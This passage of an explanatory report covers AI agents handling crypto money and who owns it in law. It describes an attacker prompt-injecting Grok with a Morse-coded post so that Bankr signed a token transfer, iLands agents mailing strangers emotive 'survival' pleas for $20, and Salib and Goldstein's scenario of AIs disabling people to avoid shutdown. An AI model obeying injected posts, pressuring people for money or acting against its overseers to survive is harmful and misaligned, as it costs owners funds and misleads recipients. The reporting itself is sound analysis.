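The fees had arrived partly in DRB, and by May 2026 the wallet held at least 3 billion DRB, or 3% of the supply. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes how an attacker took the tokens. The attacker first gave the wallet a Bankr Club Membership, an NFT that unlocked all of Bankr's transfer functions. The attacker then sent Grok a coded message on X, in Morse code according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Grok's output included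 an instruction to transfer the 3 billion tokens, and Bankr signed the payment.

Bankr used to block replies from Grok to prevent this, but the developers dropped the block when they rewrote the software. They have since restored it and added a setting that lets users turn off payments triggered by replies on X.

Both the launch and the theft depended on a stranger sending the wallet a token that unlocked a function. When a token carries a permission, an outsider can change what the wallet's software may do by sending it that token. Nobody was managing the wallet, so there was no one to question why a stranger had bought it a membership.

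Bankr's team said of Grok's X account that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". If so, xAI could have spent the money at any time. But Deployer said the wallet had no administrator at xAI, and there is no public sign that the company ever used it or took part in the launches. Bankr also said that it held no keys. That may be true if Privy held them, but Bankr's software turned posts into signed payments, and its developers had cut off Grok's access and then accidentally restored it. While Grok had access, anyone who could get it to post the right words could also spend the money.

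Grok's spending power let the attacker take tokens worth about $174,000, which the attacker quickly sold. About 80% of the money was later returned to Bankr. The DRB Task Force said the attacker offered to return it only after members of the token's community found out who the attacker was. The remaining 20%, or about $35,000, was still in dispute when BeInCrypto reported the case. Bankr and DRB's holders argued over getting the money back, and BeInCrypto's account of the negotiations does not mention xAI.

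The holders had already lost far more on the token's price. DRB's market capitalisation peaked at over $40 million, according to Coinlive, and FX Empire's *DebtReliefBot (DRB) Profile & Statistics* showed about $6 million on 19 May 2026.

### OpenClaw, Moltbook and borrowed names

Grok's wallet was a side effect of a public reply. In early 2026, hobbyists began giving agents accounts and money on purpose. Many used OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to whatever tools its user allows. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it ClawdBot and then Moltbot. According to BeInCrypto, he dropped the first name because Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and scammers then took over his online identity to promote fake tokens.

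Steinberger said that he would never launch a coin, that any project listing him as a coin's owner was a scam, and "No, I will not accept fees." People were offering him fees because many launchpads let a token's creator name someone else to receive the creator's fees, which gives that person a reason to mention the token. This works better than sending dog-themed coins to Vitalik Buterin, since the famous person earns money from trading without having to sell anything.

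Those tokens came from people using an agent's name. It is much harder to show that an agent launched a token itself. OpenClaw's users also had Moltbook, a social network on which agents post and people are "welcome to observe". According to the joining instructions Willison reproduces, a person sends the agent a link, the agent signs up and returns a second link, and the person posts on X to "verify ownership". This connects each agent to a person but does not show which of them thought of a given post, since an owner can easily tell an agent to announce a token.

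Crediting a token to an agent would require both a transaction signed from a wallet its software could use and a log of its owner's instructions. Bankr had already made such transactions easy, so some agents on Moltbook may well have launched tokens, but no public record from those weeks seems to include the owners' instructions. Michael Riegler analysed Moltbook with a colleague at the Norwegian research institute Simula. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports his view that the site resembled a sophisticated crypto scam, with people manipulating the bots and the bots manipulating one another.

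Moltbook was also less active than its membership suggested. In the snapshot that Willison reproduces, 32,912 agents had written 3,130 posts, so at least nine in ten had never started a discussion.

### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

The best-documented OpenClaw agent with money was Lobstar Wilde, which belonged to Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash announced on 20 February 2026 that he had given the agent a wallet and the goal of turning $50,000 into $1 million. But in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun. He gave it an account on X and access to trading services, and it could make payments without his approval.

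Within hours, strangers launched a token called LOBSTAR, named the agent's wallet as the recipient of the fees, and gave the wallet 5% of the supply. LOBSTAR was another token made by people using an agent's name, but this time the agent's software could trade it. When someone begged for money in its replies, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent it to them and mocked them in a post. These posts attracted traders, whose trades earned the wallet more fees.

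On Sunday 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and then sent the user all of its LOBSTAR tokens, about 52 million.

Pash traces the mistake to a 200-character limit on tool names. The agent had produced a longer name, and the model's provider then rejected every request that included the conversation. OpenClaw normally handles a long conversation by having the model save important facts to files and write a summary. Here the model could do neither because it never received the request, so Pash had to start a new session.

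The files describing the agent's character survived, and Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars from them but didn't learn that its wallet already held 5% of the supply. After buying $300 worth of tokens for the man with the uncle, it checked the balance, saw 52 million tokens, worth about 1,500 times what it had just spent, and assumed they all came from that purchase.

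The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says the agent misinterpreted the request. If Pash is right, the agent understood the request but misread its own balance. The title is wrong that the agent transferred its "entire crypto holdings", since the wallet still held other funds.

*AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* reports that some people on X suspected a publicity stunt. The ledger can show that the agent bought a small amount of LOBSTAR just before sending the large one, as Pash describes, but only his own logs could show why. He names the error message and says a newer version had apparently fixed the bug, so other OpenClaw users could check most of his explanation. That makes an accident more likely than a stunt, although a stunt would have cost less than the headlines suggest because the recipient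 got so little for the tokens.

| Measure of the gift | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paper value, Pash | $450,000 |
| Paper value, SolanaFloor | $441,000 |
| Paper value, ForkLog | $250,000 |
| What the recipient made by selling | $40,000 |

The recipient made about 9% of the $441,000. If they sold everything at once into a single pool, the constant-product formula implies that the pool held only about 5 million LOBSTAR and $44,000. The sale would have cut the price by 99%, but buyers could have restored it by spending $40,000. This makes Pash's claim that the market capitalisation had passed its earlier level within an hour less surprising.

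The publicity brought in more than the mistake cost. Pash writes that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, up from $50,000 three days earlier. He doesn't say how much of that was fees and how much was tokens valued at their last price, but either would have come from people trading LOBSTAR. The agent used some of the money to pay strangers $500 each for small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone.

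Lobstar Wilde had more direct control over money than Truth Terminal or Luna. The model chose who got paid, and nobody could veto a transfer before it happened. Pash supplied the wallet, the software and the starting money, and he could end a session at any time. He could presumably also have moved the funds himself. He treated them as his own, writing that he gave his agent $50,000 "and lost $450,000". A stranger gained $40,000 through the agent's spending power, but the ownership of the remaining funds did not change. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have prevented the loss and still allowed every gift and fee that Pash describes the agent paying on purpose.

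### The iLands appeals

In September 2026 journalists, academics and programmers began complaining about e-mails from AI agents asking for work. The agents came from iLands, a platform that the startup PawLogic had launched in late July. Users create an agent with a name and a character, and the agent can post, trade with other agents and write to people outside the platform.

Many of the messages asked for about $20. One agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its "first $20 from outside the platform". It wrote that its token budget shrank with every action, which made finding work "a survival mechanic for me". *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that Yun's profile picture looked like a child. Other agents made only business requests. *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* (Jay) reproduces an email in which an agent called Razzlo offered a programmer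 a research brief on his competitors for a flat $20, with no mention of survival. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes another agent that wanted a games site to announce its five-page adventure.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, received about 40 such e-mails in a week. He said that most of them asked for money, either as a donation or as payment for work (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*).

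#### Who set the budget

PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the platform's rules in a statement that Smith (2026) posted as a screenshot. Its tokens are credits on the platform's own books, unlike the crypto tokens in the other cases, and 1,000 of them represent about $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and uses about 230 a day on average, so its allowance lasts between two and six weeks. An agent that runs out goes into "Deep Rest".

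Deep Rest pauses an agent until someone tops up its balance, and PawLogic keeps the agent's memory and possessions in the meantime. According to Tang's figures, 173 of about 27,000 agents (0.6%) were in Deep Rest in September. "Survival" is therefore a strong word for what was at stake, and $20 is a large sum by the platform's standards, enough to run an average agent for 87 days.

Running an agent costs money, which is why Tang wrote that the company "didn't invent token scarcity". But PawLogic decided how many tokens an agent gets and what happens when they run out. It was already paying much of the bill, and could have paid all of it for agents that were about to stop. It could also have left the balance out of the text the model receives, so that the agents would have had no low balance to plead about.

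Tang apologised to Sebo, saying a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". According to Tangermann, Tang also told another researcher, who felt that an agent had tried to manipulate him, that no human had chosen the target or the framing. This may well be accurate. A model with a shrinking balance, a character to play and an e-mail account can start asking for money without further instructions, and the human writing in its training data includes many such appeals. But that explanation makes PawLogic responsible for the situation, if not for each e-mail.

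iLands also encouraged its agents to earn outside income. Its home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, refers to a "First Paycheck program" and presents an agent's cold e-mail to the philosopher Henry Shevlin as a success story. The page dates from late October and gives no start date for the programme, so it may have begun after the e-mails to Sebo.

#### Who paid, and who got the money

A few people did pay. Conor Bronsdon, a podcast host, describes buying an article from an agent called Sarah Kelly in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026). He paid $5 through a card link the agent had sent him, then another $3 for more detail. The other sales in the table come from iLands' home page.

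| Agent | What it sold | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Kristie Hart | Contract to make a client easier to find locally | $105 |
| Miya | Rights to a two-song series | $100 |
| Arden | History of the Hoosac Tunnel | $25 |
| Colin Grigson | Bassline for a song | $25 |
| Aria Darklight | D&D adventure | $20 |
| Sarah Kelly | Article about its running costs | $8 |

These sales add up to $283. Tang's figures put the network's computing at about $6,200 a day in September, so the sales would have covered a little over an hour. iLands mentions a few other sales without giving prices, but a company choosing 20 agents to feature out of 77,508 would probably include its biggest earners. One agent offered reporters at 404 Media a tip that AI agents were selling and "almost nobody's buying".

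Bronsdon's $8 became iLands credits. The agent could spend them on replies, at about ten tokens each, or on images and video, all sold by PawLogic. In effect, he covered PawLogic's cost of running one of its own agents. Ernie Smith, whose newsletter Tedium carried *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), concluded that the agents were working to pay for their own tokens, not to enrich their creators. Koebler thinks the creators could in theory profit. Money from books sold on Amazon or games sold on itch.io goes to the holder of the seller's account, presumably a person.

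PawLogic's press release *iLands launches* (2026) says that payment stays with the agent. It also reports that some agents formed a group called Sanctuary, which pooled tokens to rescue members close to running out. PawLogic then imposed a daily limit on transfers, and the group had to write IOUs. Bank customers who face a transfer limit can move their money to another bank, but an iLands agent runs on PawLogic's software and can't spend its tokens anywhere else.

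PawLogic also gains from agents that earn nothing. It records the information each agent had, its assets and its choices, and plans to train models on these records. It also hopes to build a system that predicts how agents would respond to a new price or rule, and Yun's 26 days without an order are useful data for this. An agent's creator has some influence over its character, but PawLogic runs the software, keeps the balances and can change the rules for everyone. The people who received the e-mails lost the most, and they could not stop the messages until PawLogic added an unsubscribe link.

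Nobody has measured how persuasive the appeals were. The donation experiment with Claude had a control group, but nobody knows how many e-mails the iLands agents sent per sale. The pleading also may not be why the buyers paid. Bronsdon had gone looking for an agent to talk to, and he paid because he was curious about the token economy.

An agent with a crypto wallet could take a stranger's money without a platform converting it into credits. That same September, the security expert Bruce Schneier received an e-mail from an agent based on Claude and published it in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The agent's operator had given it a rented server with full administrative access, a budget for the model, a wallet on Base containing $4.75, and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. The agent could make real payments, but it was not allowed to use the operator's identity,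 forge documents or claim to be human.

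## Who owns the money in law and who answers for losses

If the agent that e-mailed Schneier had turned its $4.75 into $10, the money would almost certainly have belonged to its operator. Software can't own property in the United States or in New Zealand, where Ayrey lives. Lazar wrote in 2024 that an AI agent is, legally, basically software that the person who deploys it operates.

### Why an AI can't be the owner

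An owner has to be a legal person, which is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that has rights and duties under the law. No statute in either country gives an AI that status, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule it out. American courts have come closest to the question in copyright cases. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler could not register the copyright in a picture he credited to his AI system alone, partly because a copyright belongs at first to the author and a machine can't own property.

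An AI wouldn't have to understand what it owns for the law to make it an owner. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and gave it the parts of its bed that the Crown had owned. Two people act for the river, one nominated by the government and the other by the Māori tribes connected with the river. Parliament could do something similar for an AI, but it hasn't. Ayrey's guardianship looks a little like the river's, except that he designed it himself and no statute sets out who may choose or remove the guardians.

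The tokens can have an owner. In 2020, New Zealand's High Court ruled in the liquidation of Cryptopia, a hacked exchange, that cryptocurrencies are property and that Cryptopia had held them in trust for its customers.

### Who owns a gift to a persona

A valid gift needs a giver who intends to give, a handover, and a recipient who can accept. If the giver meant the AI to have the tokens, the gift lacks a recipient who can accept it. A court could then decide that the gift failed and the giver still owns the tokens. More likely, it would treat the operator as the recipient, because the operator held the key and kept what arrived.

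Andreessen's bitcoin is the easy case, since he later acknowledged that he had in effect sent the money to Ayrey. The makers of PlanetAI and SCOOP wanted publicity and would have had trouble proving that they expected software to become the legal owner. Donors who sent tokens after 21 October 2024 have a slightly better argument. They could say Ayrey took their tokens as a trustee, because he had by then promised to pass the wallet to an entity that would serve the bot. But when a trust fails because it has no valid beneficiary, the property normally goes back to the people who provided it. If a court took literally the claim that the bot owned the tokens, it might therefore return them to the donors.

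It is harder to say who owns the tokens in Grok's wallet. The law lets people refuse gifts, and xAI never showed any sign of accepting the DRB tokens. Bankr's software could move them, but Bankr did not claim to own them. This uncertainty about ownership may be why Bankr and DRB's holders argued over the recovered money.

The owner also owes any tax. Lazar doubted that giving Truth Terminal legal authority over its wallet would "much impress the IRS", the US tax agency. Recipients in the United States pay no income tax on gifts, but the Supreme Court held in 1960 that a gift must come from "detached and disinterested generosity". Tokens that someone sends in the hope of a mention are probably income, so the owner would owe tax on their market value when they arrive.

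If the rate is 30% and the agency accepts the last traded price, the tax on PlanetAI's $5.8 million gift would be $1.74 million, about twelve times what selling all the tokens could have raised. An owner could and should argue for a much lower valuation, but doing so would cost money. For Ayrey, New Zealand's Inland Revenue probably matters more than the IRS. It also treats crypto as property, and it taxes profits on crypto that someone acquired in order to sell.

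### Trusts, charities and ordinary companies

In a trust, the trustees legally own the property and must use it for a beneficiary or a purpose. An AI can't be a beneficiary because it has no standing to take the trustees to court. Pets have no standing either, but most US states now allow a trust for an animal, with a person to enforce it. The model law that most states have adopted also allows trusts for other non-charitable purposes, which might include keeping a particular program running, but normally for no more than 21 years. New Zealand's courts generally refuse to uphold such trusts, so a trust for Truth Terminal there would need human beneficiaries or a charitable purpose.

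A trustee also has a duty to invest prudently, which usually means spreading the risk. A trustee put in charge of 500 kinds of memecoin might have to sell most of them quickly unless the trust deed said otherwise, so even a conscientious one could upset the donors more than Ayrey did. A dishonest trustee could keep paying the operator's own lab for "training" and claim that the AI needed it. Probably nobody would object if the operator had written the deed and named a friend as enforcer.

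A non-profit has no owners who can take its profits. If it is a charity, the government can also intervene, usually through the state attorney general in America and the charities regulator in New Zealand. A non-profit is therefore the best conventional option for stopping an operator from taking the money for himself, although it could still pay him a reasonable salary. Research into how language models behave could qualify as a charitable purpose, but publishing crude jokes probably would not. The directors would owe their duty to the purpose, so they could retire Truth Terminal if they decided that a newer model served the research better.

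An ordinary company is simpler to set up but does the least for the AI. The company would own the tokens, and its shareholders could vote to pay themselves the money.

| Arrangement | Legal owner of the tokens | Who can challenge misuse | Who pays tax and debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps the wallet | Operator | Donors or buyers the operator misled | Operator |
| Trust | Trustees | The enforcer, or human beneficiaries | Trustees, mostly from the trust's assets |
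| Charity | The charity | Its directors and a public official | The charity, usually exempt from income tax |
| Ordinary company | The company | Shareholders | The company |
| Company without members | The company | Possibly nobody | The company |

A person who deceives token buyers can be sued personally under any of these arrangements. The choice of arrangement changes who bears the ordinary debts.

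### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed the last arrangement in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American form of company whose owners are called members. Its founders set most of its rules in a contract called the operating agreement.

In Bayern's method, a founder forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides, gives the company its assets, and then resigns. The company is still a legal person, which can own tokens, make contracts and sue, but no human owns it or has to approve what it does. This gives the program much of the practical benefit of legal personhood, although it isn't a legal person itself.

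Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern reads at least some of these provisions as defaults that an operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, replied that courts would not read the statutes in a way their drafters never intended. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought the method would work, which alarmed him because criminals could use companies with nobody to punish. He doubted that states would close the loophole, because they compete for company registrations.

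No court appears to have ruled on such a company, so anyone with $40 million in memecoins would be sensible to assume that it might not survive a lawsuit. New Zealand law doesn't allow one, because a company there must have at least one shareholder and a human director.

Even if the method works, it settles only who owns the tokens, not who can move them. A founder who kept a copy of the private key could still empty the wallet, though this would be theft from the company. If the key existed only inside a TEE, a creditor could sue the company and win, but no person would be able to make the payment.

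### Memecoins and US securities law

Buyers of a security get much better legal protection than buyers of most other things. The seller has to register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed information, or qualify for an exemption. If the seller does neither, the buyer can generally demand a refund without proving deception.

Tokens rarely resemble shares, so the dispute is usually over whether the sale was an "investment contract". Under *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case, a sale is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

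In February 2025 the SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* concluded that typical memecoins fail this test, because promoters don't pool the buyers' money to develop a business and any profit comes from speculation and market sentiment. Hyping a coin online and getting it listed on exchanges is probably not enough effort to count. The staff added that neither buyers nor holders "are protected by the federal securities laws". The statement had no legal force, and it did not cover products that are memecoins in name only.

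Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, objected that the staff had an incomplete view of the law and that promoters generally issue memecoins to make money. She was surely right about the promoters' motives, but the *Howey* test depends on what buyers could reasonably expect the promoters to do. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) noted in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that the staff's statement also left open who would oversee memecoins.

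The full commission took a similar position in March 2026, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) agreed to follow it. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) replaces the staff's view and sorts crypto assets into five classes: digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities. It treats memecoins as digital collectibles, like trading cards, but counts Dogecoin and Shiba Inu, which also began as jokes, as digital commodities because their value is tied to working crypto systems. Courts aren't bound by this interpretation and still apply *Howey* themselves.

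A collectible can be sold as part of an investment contract, as the citrus plots were. Under the 2026 interpretation, this depends mainly on what the issuer promised before or during the sale. A promise counts for more if it appears on the issuer's website or official accounts and comes with a timetable, named staff, a source of funding and an explanation of how holders will profit. Promises by enthusiasts unconnected to the issuer don't count. The contract can also extend to later buyers of the token, until the issuer has kept its promises or clearly and publicly abandoned them.

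Under the interpretation, a promise without any workable plan probably creates no reasonable expectation of profit. A developer who publishes a budget and milestones therefore takes on more risk under securities law than one who writes only that an agent will make everybody rich. This has some logic, because nobody should rely on a bare boast, but people who bought agent tokens in late 2024 often had little else to go on.

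Other laws apply to memecoins. Prosecutors can charge a dishonest promoter with wire fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act against deceptive advertising. WilmerHale's *The State of Meme Coin Regulation* (2025) also points to guidance from New York's financial regulator. The SEC calls memecoins collectibles, but they may also be commodities under the law. If they are, the CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation, but it has no general power to supervise the exchanges where people buy them. The Clarity Act would have given the CFTC a larger role, but PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) reports that the bill failed a procedural vote on 15 September.

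### Two invented tokens

Suppose a stranger creates a joke token called PICKLE and sends 2% of the supply to the wallet of a chatbot persona, Gherkin. Gherkin's operator approves a post that reads "I endorse PICKLE". The price rises tenfold, then collapses, and a buyer who spent $1,000 near the top sells their tokens for $50.

PICKLE is a collectible, and its creator promised no work that would raise its value. Gherkin's post doesn't change that, since it came from a third party and promised no work either. The buyer can't use securities law to recover the $950.

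The buyer would have to show deception. If the operator had secretly bought PICKLE, approved the post and sold to the people who read it, the buyer could sue for fraud or under a state's consumer law. The buyer could sue on the same grounds if the token's creator paid for the endorsement and nobody disclosed the payment. The FTC's endorsement guides require such disclosures, and since 2023 they have covered computer-generated characters. An operator in New Zealand could also face a claim under that country's Fair Trading Act, which bans misleading conduct in business.

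"The bot wrote it" would be a poor defence for an operator who had approved the post, and it may not work even for one who hadn't. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but they are unlikely to be more sympathetic to the argument.

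The buyer probably has no claim against anyone if the operator disclosed the free tokens and never traded on what he knew, as Ayrey says of his own GOAT. GOAT closely resembles PICKLE in most respects, and most people who lost money on GOAT probably have no claim either.

Suppose a developer raises $2 million by selling a token called HARVEST, tied to an agent that will do bookkeeping for small firms. On the website, the developer names four engineers and promises 100 customers by June. Half of the agent's income will go to buying HARVEST on the market, which should push up its price.

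This is very likely an investment contract, because the buyers' money goes into one project and the developer has told them in detail how the team's work will make them a profit. If the sale was neither registered nor exempt, someone who paid the developer $1,000 and later sold for $50 could claim the $950 loss, plus interest, even if every word on the website was true. If the token had given holders a direct right to part of the income, it would not have met the definition of a collectible. The ai16z token has the same problem, because it gave holders a claim on the fund's assets.

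The developer could argue in defence that the agent earns the money. The *Howey* test requires profits to come from the efforts of "others", and no court appears to have decided whether software can be one of them. The 2026 interpretation offers some support, since it treats a token as a commodity if its value comes from the automatic operation of a working crypto system. But such a system has no central party in control, whereas HARVEST's developer chooses the model, writes its instructions, pays for the server and looks for customers.

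The defence against securities law gets stronger as the agent becomes more independent, so a developer who relies on it has to insist that the agent runs itself. If people were secretly doing the work, that claim is the false statement a buyer needs to prove fraud.

### The suits so far

Buyers of agent tokens have sued over claims of this kind under consumer and fraud law, not securities law. Burwick Law filed both leading cases in federal court in New York. The first, *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), concerns Zerebro, the persona whose token was once Truth Terminal's largest holding. Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian buyer, sued Zerebro's founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, on 9 February.

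The complaint alleges that the founders never built a working autonomous agent or the other products they advertised. It also alleges that they got a large share of the tokens for nothing and used a network of wallets to create the appearance of real trading while they sold. It puts buyers' losses in the tens of millions of dollars and makes six claims:

- Deceptive practices and false advertising are two separate claims under New York's consumer statutes, which can triple the damages for deliberate deception. According to the complaint, buyers don't each have to prove that they relied on the deception under the first statute. Only people who bought while living in New York are covered.
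- Fraud and negligent misrepresentation are open to all buyers, but they require proof that buyers relied on false statements.
- Breach of contract treats the promises in the project's white paper and on its website as terms that buyers accepted by purchasing the token.
- Unjust enrichment would make the founders hand back what they gained. The complaint also asks the court to treat any assets traceable to the scheme as held in trust for the buyers.

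The contract claim looks like the weakest of these, since many buyers got their tokens from a pool and never dealt with the founders. The fraud claim would be much stronger if the wallets belonged to the founders, because the ledger records what those wallets did. No ruling on the allegations appears to have been published.

The buyers have practical reasons to avoid securities claims. They would first have to prove that the token was sold as a security, and the SEC's recent views are against them in many cases. The right to a refund for an unregistered sale also lasts only a year, and these tokens launched in October 2024. *Lee v. Pasternak*, a suit over the launchpad token LAUNCHCOIN, makes much the same consumer-law claims and adds others under California statutes. This suggests the lawyers see agent tokens as ordinary failed tokens with an unusual sales pitch.

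The second case is the ai16z suit, which Walters settled with a group of holders. The Block reported that the claims included false advertising, deceptive practices, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. The proposed class covered everyone who bought the token over about 18 months, according to ClaimDepot. A settlement binds people who weren't parties only if a court approves it for the whole class. If Walters settled only with the group, other buyers could still sue, although he says there is nothing left to collect.

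That suit also named the DAO as a defendant. This could have mattered to active members, because a DAO that never registers as a company may count as a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let a suit based on this theory go ahead against Lido, a much larger DAO, and some of its investors, including Andreessen's firm.

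No regulator in the United States appears to have brought a case over an agent token. In both suits, the buyers could name the founders. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, notes that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but that nobody has settled what happens when anonymous developers run one on decentralised infrastructure. The public still doesn't know who created GOAT, even though the creator used no novel infrastructure, just an account on Pump.fun.

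### Should an AI be allowed to own property?

The best-known recent argument for changing the law is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. It concerns future AIs whose goals conflict with ours. People can switch off or retrain such an AI at any time, so it has a reason to disable them first. People who foresee this also have a reason to act first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

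Salib and Goldstein would give these AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI that could work for pay and keep the money would have something to lose from a conflict, and it might gain more from decades of trade than from a fight it could lose. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

The cooperation argument for AI property rights offers little support for ownership by Truth Terminal. The model ignored an offer of its own wallet and later kept trying to give its money away, so there is no sign that property would give it a reason to cooperate. Legal title would also be worth little to a model whose operator could retrain it until it agreed to hand everything over. Lazar asks whether the law should treat an agent that supports itself for years, and can both gain and lose, as a separate entity that people could sue for defamation. No agent in these cases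 has supported itself for that long.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that letting victims sue an AI would more likely protect the people behind it than help the victims. Suppose an operator puts $10,000 in a persona's name and token buyers lose $5 million because of its posts. If only the persona is liable, the buyers recover a fifth of a cent per dollar lost. The law could prevent this by keeping the operator liable too or requiring insurance, but the operator would then have much less reason to want the persona to own anything.

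It is also unclear what exactly the owner would be. Ayrey could copy Truth Terminal's parameters and run two versions with different instructions, and their outputs might conflict over whether to make a payment. A company avoids this problem because a public register or its own records show who can act for it. A registered AI would need a rule about which copy's output counts, and someone other than its operator to apply that rule.
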